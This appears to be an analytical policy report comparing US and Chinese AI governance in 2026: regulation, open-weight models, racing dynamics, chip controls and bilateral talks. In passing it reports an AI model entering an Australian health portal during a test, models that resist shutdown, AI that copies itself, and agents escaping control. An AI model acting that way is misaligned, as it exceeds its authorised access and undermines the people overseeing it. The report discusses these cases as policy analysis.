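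Moonshot's next release partly addressed the critics' concerns. On 24 October, the company announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) wrote that Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Outsiders could not check the company's figures until it published the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November.

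Reducing an ability probably protects an open model better than teaching it to refuse, because a user has less to unlock. Someone with enough skill and computing power might still train the ability back in. The change also does not affect the original K3, which people had been able to download since the summer.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* inferred that Beijing has not treated open-weight releases as too dangerous, because officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. It also noted that open models spread Chinese technology and win goodwill abroad. But according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including by banning their public release. China had new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia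 AI's newsletter argued that they would not end open-weight releases.

Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the closest a Chinese developer has come to the tiered approach. Zhipu can halt the release if early users find a serious problem, but only before it publishes the weights.

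## Political system or competitive position as the explanation

In the opening that China Money Network published, VOA attributed the two countries' regulatory strategies to their political systems and strategic priorities. Both countries have reversed important AI policies since 2023 without changing their political systems, so those systems alone cannot explain the reversals.

### Three explanations and what would count against them

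The first explanation is the political system. The Chinese Communist Party stays in power partly by controlling what people can read and by preventing any company from becoming a rival centre of influence. It therefore wants to control the AI output the public sees and the firms that build AI, and it can order ministries and local governments to impose that control. In the United States, a national law has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, and courts can strike it down. Companies can lobby at every stage, and the First Amendment limits what the government can forbid people to publish. If the political system determines policy, China should adopt strict rules quickly and keep them, while the United States should have few binding rules whoever is president.

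Another explanation is each country's competitive position. The United States has the best frontier models and wants to keep its lead. China is short of advanced chips, largely because of American export controls, and hopes that using AI widely will bring growth. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* called for faster adoption in almost every industry from 2025 to 2035. If position decides policy, a country's rules should change when its position does and otherwise stay much the same.

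VOA's opening does not consider companies' experience with severe risks. The companies known to have encountered the most severe ones are mostly American. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, said American firms may have sensed risks that Chinese developers have not yet noticed, Lianhe Zaobao reported. He thought Chinese companies might have to get closer to the American level before they saw them. If he is right, rules on severe risk can be expected to follow incidents, and Chinese concern can be expected to grow as Chinese models improve.

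### Washington's reversals

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests and gave many tasks to separate agencies. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), an academic comparison of the United States, China and the European Union, considered this approach fragmented but expected experienced specialists to make enforcement clearer and more effective. There was little time to test that expectation, because Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes Trump's approach as promoting innovation and keeping regulation from holding the industry back.

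The simplest explanation for Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is that a different party won the election. The United States had the same constitution and led in frontier AI under both presidents, so neither its political system nor its competitive position explains the change. A sudden fear of losing that lead does not explain it either. DeepSeek released R1, the model that shook American confidence, on the day Trump revoked the order, but the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform.

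The political system does explain why the reversal was so easy. Biden had used an executive order because Congress had not passed an AI law, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Repealing a statute would have taken a vote in both houses.

Trump's own policy changed too. In 2025 he wanted to remove barriers to AI, but by the summer of 2026 he had set up voluntary reviews of frontier models, and his Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend one of the models. The president, the political system and the race with China were the same. The most visible change was in what the models could do, as Anthropic's Mythos had shown in April.

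This is probably the best evidence that experience matters, though Chinese models were also improving, which gave Washington another reason to guard American ones. But the reporting duties Biden imposed came almost three years before the hacking incidents of 2026, so experience must include not only incidents but also warnings from the people who build the models, many of whom work for American companies and can easily reach American officials.

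### California against Washington

*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) describes Trump's policy as an "about-face" toward "unbridled AI dominance". That shift was limited to the federal government, while California, New York and Illinois passed binding laws on frontier AI.

Federalism explains how they could do this while Congress did nothing, but not why California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature, so divided government was not the obstacle. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a governor who worries about driving such companies away has much the same problem as a president who worries about China. The narrower law California passed a year later fits that explanation.

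Free speech law is a firmer constraint. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted speech. China had adopted national rules on deepfakes two years earlier, which included a duty to follow the "correct political direction".

### China's reversals

In April 2023, a month after Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of users, China's internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules on generative AI. The draft made providers responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) considered this standard potentially impossible to meet for models trained on text from millions of websites.

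According to a 2025 paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final measures in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The draft had given providers three months to retrain a model after they learnt that some of its content had become illegal. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* attributed the final version's softer wording of this and other provisions to likely consultation with industry.

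The political system alone does not explain China's policy, because it did not require the CAC to give way to scholars and a search company. The CAC relaxed the technical demands and exempted models that companies do not offer to the public, but kept the filing system and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". It seems to have made these concessions because of competition with American companies, and kept the other rules because of the political system. The exemption for internal models, China's weakest point on severe risk, therefore comes partly from the country's wish to catch up.

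The Carnegie Endowment generalises from this case, arguing that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. It argues that economic growth has a similar effect to technological confidence.

| Period | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
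| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in important areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Campaign against large technology firms, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, general AI law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Wider use of AI together with new controls |

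The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only four periods, and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose where each period began and ended. The second period fits less well than it first appears, because the campaign against technology firms began in 2020, when growth was low. Some of the campaign's rules had also been in preparation for years, so their timing may reflect the ministries' slow drafting as much as the leaders' confidence.

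The latest period is more informative because confidence and growth now push policy in opposite directions. The leadership has apparently not chosen between control and growth. Since 2025 Beijing has promoted AI in every industry while also requiring labels on AI-generated content. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen DeepSeek's investors, and some of its staff have had to hand in their passports.

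China's pattern is also the reverse of America's. Confidence led Beijing to add controls, whereas Trump cited a large American lead as he promised not to stifle AI. If competitive position had the same effect everywhere, the two governments should have reacted alike. The political system may explain the difference, because a party that always wants more control will take it when its competitive position allows, while an American president may not want more.

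### The missing AI law

China's retreat from a general AI law is even harder to explain by its political system. The draft law that the State Council announced in 2023 had made no visible progress two years later, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). Delegates to the national legislature kept proposing an AI law, but the legislature's committees had nothing meaningful to report, according to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

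The State Council's 2026 legislative plan promised faster AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it lists for submission to the legislature is an AI law (translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). AI is also missing from a longer list of drafts in preparation. The legislature's own plan puts AI among projects that need more research and drafting, to be debated later if circumstances allow.

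The Carnegie Endowment connects the original delay with the push for growth. Zhi Zhenfeng, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper Legal Daily of another reason, which is that lawmakers must first understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well current rules work. Until then, he prefers narrow rules for particular problems, which officials call "small, fast and agile" legislation. Trump's science adviser also prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, although he works in a very different political system.

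Two days before the October guidelines, eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026) presented the European Union as a third path. The EU passed a general AI law in 2024 even though it needed the agreement of an elected parliament and a majority of its 27 governments. China could pass one far more easily but has not. Whether power is concentrated or divided therefore does not determine whether a country has a general AI law. The EU has fewer frontier developers to protect, which better fits the explanation based on competitive position.

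### How Chinese rules are written

Outsiders often assume that Chinese AI policy comes from a single will. Asia Society's 2023 paper *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* attributes much of the language in China's AI rules to Xi's determination to prevent any other centre of power. It describes the government as "free from the burden of compromise" and able to settle its differences quickly and in secret.

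Matt Sheehan traced individual provisions to their origins and described a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event or a new technology creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and finally ministries compete to write the rule. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

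Both the Party's concerns and public pressure shaped China's rules on recommendation algorithms. In 2017 the Party turned against Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Party's control over the news. Concern about losing that control became the core of the rules. In 2020 a magazine article based on research by Chinese sociologists described how algorithms set dangerous delivery times for food delivery workers. The article caused a public outcry, and the rules signed in December 2021 included protections for workers, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024).

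Companies influenced the next set of rules. Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a milder alternative to "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

Rivalry between ministries also matters. The internet regulator, the CAC, wrote the April 2023 draft alone, but the planning agency, the NDRC, was the second of seven signatories to the final version. The order of signatures is a rough measure of influence in China. The Carnegie Endowment takes the NDRC's position as a sign that economic planners had gained influence relative to the CAC.

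Xi mostly sets the direction. The October guidelines' promise of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI repeats a phrase from a speech he gave in 2018. Sheehan found no sign that Xi edited the early AI rules, although Xi personally intervened to stop the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company.

The central government's power over local governments is also limited. Provinces compete for investment and turn Beijing's slogans into their own targets. Liaoning, for instance, aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. This may be why the October guidelines warn officials so sternly against bubbles.

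Chinese rule-making is still not open in the American sense. Scholars could argue about training data and delivery workers, but not about whether a chatbot should be free to criticise the Party. Sheehan was also writing in 2023 and 2024, before AI became as important to the leadership as it is now. Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, and he may intervene more now than he did when Sheehan wrote.

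### The fear of losing control

Some analysts think the Party's concern for its own power explains most of Chinese AI policy. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Halter, 2026), a commentary on State Security Minister Chen Yixin's September article, notes that Chinese leaders and technology executives said little about runaway AI while their American counterparts called for a slowdown. Halter thinks the Party worries mainly that AI could weaken its control of politics.

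This fits the content rules and Chen's list of risks, which starts with political security. Sheehan also ranks information control first among the aims of China's early AI rules, ahead of addressing AI's effects on society and leading the world in the technology.

Fear alone would have led the CAC to hold chatbots back, but the number of generative AI services it accepted nearly quadrupled in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials had become confident they could control what the models wrote. They may also have decided that a chatbot is less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions.

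That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If strict rules are evidence that the Party is afraid and lenient rules are evidence that it feels safe, no rule could count against the theory. A better test would be a case where officials knowingly accepted weaker political controls for the sake of growth. The 2023 softening was not such a case, because the political requirements stayed in place.

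The Party could fear both losing power and losing control of AI, because a model that its operators cannot control would threaten the Party along with everyone else.

### Development first in both countries

Others think the two governments want much the same thing. Lin Ching-fu, who heads a technology law institute at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that both assume AI should develop quickly and that competition limits the choices of both. He thinks they express the same uncertainty in different policy language because their political systems differ.

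The two action plans of July 2025 support him. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* pointed out that Trump's plan was about winning a race, while the Chinese plan for global AI governance, published three days later, emphasised cooperation and dialogue. But the Chinese plan was for foreign readers, and at home the State Council was about to tell every industry to adopt AI.

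Even the two countries' methods have become more alike. Mei Yang, a Chinese commentator, argued in October that the United States was turning AI from a commercial industry into a project of national strategy. He compared Trump's Super Intelligence Force with the cross-ministry leading groups that China sets up for major tasks, because both start with a national goal and then bring in the departments they need. The comparison has limits, because a Chinese leading group can rely on Party discipline, while the Force has no statutory authority over companies.

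The two governments may still hope to gain different things from AI. Li Mingjie of Concordia AI told Lianhe Zaobao that Silicon Valley thinks mostly about superintelligence, which could give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage but might be too powerful to control. He said Chinese policymakers more often see AI as a general technology like electricity. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly describes AI as a means rather than an end for China.

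This difference in outlook could explain why severe risk has received less attention in Beijing. The origin of the outlook is less clear. China's lack of chips gives it a reason to value wide use of AI over a race to superintelligence, and its developers have had fewer frightening experiences.

However, Chinese officials can learn from foreign experience. Sheehan found that Chinese policy debates drew on American examples, including New York City's rules on algorithms. The CAC issued its guidance on AI that copies itself in 2024, before any known Chinese incident of that kind. Chinese regulators have therefore known about these dangers for some time, and experience at home may matter more for how urgently they act than for whether they are aware of the dangers.

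### Models and content

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap* (2024), one of the more careful comparisons of the two countries, by the American think tank RAND, found that American proposals usually concerned models and their developers, with closer scrutiny of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Chinese rules mostly concerned what a model produces and the companies that offer it to the public. Official Chinese documents set no computation threshold, but two drafts of an AI law written by academics included one.

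RAND linked China's focus on content to its long-standing control of information. Convenience also played a part, because the CAC had already built a registry for the algorithms behind news feeds and video apps and reused it when chatbots appeared. No American agency had a similar system to extend. The political system explains why the CAC built the registry, but its reuse helps explain why the filing rules still suit a news app better than a frontier laboratory.

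The report described two other differences. American officials had discussed the risks of open-weight models, whereas the main Chinese policy documents supported open models with few warnings, perhaps partly for economic reasons. China also preferred to set international rules through the United Nations, while the United States preferred smaller groups, mostly of allies.

RAND published the report in December 2024, and parts of it were soon out of date. Biden's order, its main example of an American rule on models, was revoked a month later. The focus on models is now more typical of state laws and bills in Congress than of White House policy. RAND also saw signs that China might start to regulate models themselves, and China's 2026 safety framework goes some way in that direction. These changes took place while both countries' political systems stayed the same.

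### Which differences each explanation accounts for

The three explanations work best for different parts of the contrast.

| Difference or similarity | Best explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China tests chatbots for political content and the United States does not | Political system, including American free speech law | Why the CAC accepted so many more services in 2024 |
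| China checks public AI services before launch | Political system, helped by a registry built for earlier apps | Why models used only inside a company are exempt |
| Washington relies on orders and an accord, while states pass laws | Political system | Why federal policy changed direction in January 2025 |
| China softened its 2023 rules and has no general AI law | Competitive position and weak growth | Why the political requirements survived |
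| American developers publish more about severe risk | Experience, and warnings from their own researchers | Why xAI does so little |
| Neither national government requires safety tests before a company uses a model internally | A shared priority on development | Why three American states regulate internal use at all |

VOA's claim is strongest on content and on the form that rules take, and weakest on severe risk, where both national governments have left most precautions to developers.

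Future events could provide more evidence for or against these explanations. The Carnegie Endowment expects Beijing to feel freer to add controls if the economy improves, so a long Chinese recovery without new controls would count against its theory. If China required tests for severe risk soon after an accident at one of its own laboratories, while growth was still weak, that would suggest experience matters more than either of the causes VOA named.

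## Whether either country can tighten its rules alone

Both countries have already tightened some AI rules without waiting for the other. China's filing system, California's SB 53 and the US Commerce Department's suspension of an Anthropic model all came while the two were racing. But none of these measures does much to slow the training of frontier models. A government that wanted to slow it would face the familiar objection that whichever country slows down will lose the lead to the other.

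The objection holds only if safety rules slow development noticeably, the rival keeps going at full speed, and the lead is worth more than the safety gained. If a rule delays a developer by only a week, for example, the race is a poor reason to reject it.

### A game with four outcomes

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show how the advice changes with the value of the lead. Suppose each country either races or is cautious, accepting slower development in return for more testing. The table ranks the outcomes for the United States from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) under three beliefs about AI. China's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

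| United States | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Racing is too dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Cautious | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Cautious | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious | Races | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to race while the other is cautious. If China is cautious, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious, so racing is better either way. China reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if both had been cautious.

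A promise of caution would not hold without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it. A treaty could work if inspectors were likely to detect cheating and the penalty outweighed the gain. Repeated dealings can also help, since a country that cheats risks retaliation later. But the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent if a country could gain a permanent lead by racing ahead once.

In the stag hunt, each country prefers caution if the other is cautious. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each country ranks mutual caution above racing alone, but with that change each does best by matching the other. Both could settle on caution, or both on racing.

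The best choice for the United States then depends on what it expects China to do. If it thinks China will be cautious with probability p, and the ranks are treated as numerical payoffs, caution is worth 1 + 3p on average and racing is worth 2 + p, so caution is better when p is above one half. Governments in this position need reliable information about each other more than they need penalties. Talks, published test results and visible restraint could all raise p.

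The last column describes leaders who think racing is so dangerous that they would hold back even if their rival raced. They might believe that their own laboratories are the most likely to lose control of a model. Their country should then tighten its rules whatever the rival does.

Public statements fit more than one of these games. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That sounds like the prisoner's dilemma. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, described something closer to a stag hunt. He said in a CCTV News programme in October that Washington and Moscow could cooperate against nuclear war in the 1950s because neither wanted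 it, and that no country today wants AI to take over.

Among other simplifications, the game treats each country as one player, although American companies are also racing each other. A national rule could ease that domestic race even if it did nothing about China.

### How much time the rules would cost

The White House calls state AI rules costly but hasn't given a figure. The cost would be hard to measure directly because nobody can observe the same company with and without the rules.

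China's experience suggests, indirectly, that a country can require a check before launch and still catch up. Despite its filing rules, its developers have stayed close enough to their American rivals to worry Washington. In October the finance portal CFi cited a research note's claim that the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing, but gave no numbers. This is weak evidence about rules on training, which the Chinese filing system doesn't cover.

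The cost of safety testing is unlikely to be the main problem for the largest companies. If a company that spends $10 billion on AI spent $50 million on testing, that would be 0.5% of its budget. Delay matters more, and its effect depends on which stage a rule slows. A company can train its next model while evaluators test the last one, so a month of testing before release need not delay the next training run by a month. A limit on training would delay the run itself.

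Some rules could protect a lead. Better security for model weights, for example, makes it harder for a rival to steal years of work. An American law requiring that security would make sense even if the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How large the lead is

Chinese AI models have trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026). Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks into one scale, then measured how long Chinese models took to match American ones. The estimate dates from the start of 2026, so it does not cover either country's latest models.

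The July tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 measured hacking ability directly instead. They also put K3 well behind the best American models, but a gap in one skill is hard to convert into a lead in months. Both methods cover only models that testers can use, so they may miss what a company has built but not released.

Suppose the American lead is seven months and both countries advance at the same pace. If every American model waited an extra month for testing before release, the lead in released models would shrink to six months and stay there. A rule that slowed American research by a tenth would shrink the lead by 1.2 months a year, so the lead would last almost six years. A rule that halved the pace of American research would eliminate the lead in 14 months.

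So it seems that either country could spend a month on testing without falling far behind, but could not slow down alone for long. The main reason to doubt this is that AI now does some of the work of AI research. If better models speed up the next round of research, a small lead can grow quickly, and a month's delay could set a country back further than this calculation suggests.

### Whether the rival would slow down

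Neither the United States nor China has promised to tighten its AI rules alone. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

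Each government also cites the other's ambitions to justify its own policy. Bessent points to Chinese models, and China's security minister has pointed to American ones. The CCTV News programme told viewers that Washington keeps regulation light to preserve its technological dominance and shuts China out to protect a monopoly. Viewers who believed this would expect any American caution to be a trick.

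But nobody has tested how China would respond to an American slowdown that didn't come with measures to hold China back. Chinese developers also took new precautions in autumn 2026 without any American slowdown, which suggests they don't base safety decisions only on how fast their rivals move. The second premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly officials' statements.

### Chips as a way to slow the other side

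Export controls let Washington slow China without slowing American companies, and it has both eased and tightened them this year. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, by the May summit in Beijing the United States had eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

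The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remains the most advanced AI chip that China can buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chips, which he said were "probably many years behind". If he is right about the chips, the United States has more room for caution than his warnings about the race imply.

Amodei wants to use chip controls to create that room. In the game, the controls mean the United States loses less by being cautious alone, since a rival short of chips can't race as fast. They may also make Beijing less willing to believe in American restraint, which would make joint caution less likely in a stag hunt. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the November curbs among the threats to the two countries' improved relations.

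### What the lead is worth

A lead in AI gives defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers get an equally powerful model. It also has economic and military value, which is much of the reason both governments want it.

A lead alone does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A company could use its lead to spend longer on testing, but only if it is willing to let the lead shrink. Those who say the country must never give up a month are therefore ruling out one of the main safety benefits of being ahead.

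On the other hand, national rules can't remove the danger from models built abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the Beijing summit that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer was in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Strict American rules would still leave Americans exposed to a poorly safeguarded Chinese model, and the reverse is true for China. Caution by one country is therefore less valuable than caution by both, but it still has value, especially for the country that builds the most capable models.

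### What the two governments have agreed

The two countries have talked about AI since 2023, and they have agreed more on communication than on limits.

| Date | Place | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | First session, on AI's risks and its global governance |
| November 2024 | Lima | Leaders affirm that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
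| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreement to hold a new government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | By American accounts, a principle on military AI and support for "minimum guardrails" |

The Geneva session went badly. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees said that the Americans arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern. The two sides may have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, approached AI as a security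 problem.

The May 2026 understanding was an agreement to talk, which China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May, a few days after Trump's visit. The ministry's spokesman said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on both development and governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI and that the chips Washington had licensed were still not reaching China.

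On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept, and that the discussion did not cover chip controls. Within days Trump and Xi agreed to establish an AI communication channel. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

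### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It is less clear whether officials also held the AI dialogue. In October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date for it and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of officials. The White House may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue.

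That meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, energy and Iran (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

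The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's first version of the pledge is broader than his second. A drone that chose its own target might break the first but not the second, if a single strike doesn't count as a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

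These accounts come from the American side, which may describe an agreement more broadly than Beijing would. After the Washington summit, for example, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the guidelines China then issued in October did not use it.

### What an incident channel can do

The usual comparison is with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to it in June 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and it began working that August. It carried written messages that let each side explain itself quickly, but it did not limit either side's missiles.

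An AI channel could do the same for an agent that breaks into foreign computers. Suppose an American company's model entered a Chinese power company's network during a test, as OpenAI's model entered an Australian health portal. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. If Washington promptly told them what had happened, that could help them find the intruder and make retaliation less likely.

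The channel could also help when AI gives a government bad information. CCTV News cited a CNN report that an AI-assisted analysis had led American forces to think a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. They prepared to board it before an officer checked the analysis and found the mistake. If such a ship were Chinese, a quick question to Beijing might settle the matter.

But a government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. OpenAI was slow to notice the Australian intrusion, and no federal law would have required it to tell the US government, which might therefore have had nothing to pass on over a hotline. Each country could make a hotline more useful by requiring its developers to monitor their agents and report serious incidents to their own government. Neither country would need the other's permission, and the rule would take little time away from training.

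The channel also can't be used to verify what a laboratory is training or to stop it from going too far. During the Cold War, satellites could be used to count missile silos. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether the chips inside are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Checking that would probably require inspectors, access to computer records, or monitoring equipment that both sides trusted. Either government might fear that inspectors would steal secrets. This kind of verification is needed to address the prisoner's dilemma, but the two countries haven't announced any.

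Even the channel's basic arrangements were unclear in mid-November. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already working. But public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold for alerts, one government could stay silent about an incident that the other considered an emergency.

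### Agreements with other countries

According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Some American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have therefore made an international promise that their government has not.

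Washington does sign some international statements on AI. A week later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a declaration by the United States and nine other countries. According to Yicai, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. The complaint is fair if such groups exclude China, but China also stayed out of the Paris Call.

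Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. China has long preferred to work through the United Nations. Trump had rejected global regulation four days before Guterres's appeal, so a framework on that schedule would probably have to begin without the United States or require very little of it.

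### Sceptics and advocates of cooperation

The record so far supports scepticism about the talks. Three years of them have produced no common safety test, and officials at the Geneva session did not agree on what the problem was. A government could also use a dialogue to look responsible while it continues the AI race. Bessent, who helped negotiate the new arrangements, warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

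Advocates can reply that the problem has changed since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment says frontier models have already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models will soon be able to do similar things. China's safety framework now describes models that resist shutdown, so its officials would find it harder to dismiss the danger as theoretical. CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that no member could contain the threat alone.

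The two groups disagree less about small steps than about large ones. A sceptic who expects Beijing to cheat on a training limit can still want a hotline for when an AI agent escapes control, just as enemies in the Cold War wanted one. Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would be useful even without trust, provided they withheld details that could help an attacker.

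Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the officials who will staff the channel and agree on which incidents require a call. Neither step would require either country to slow its AI development.
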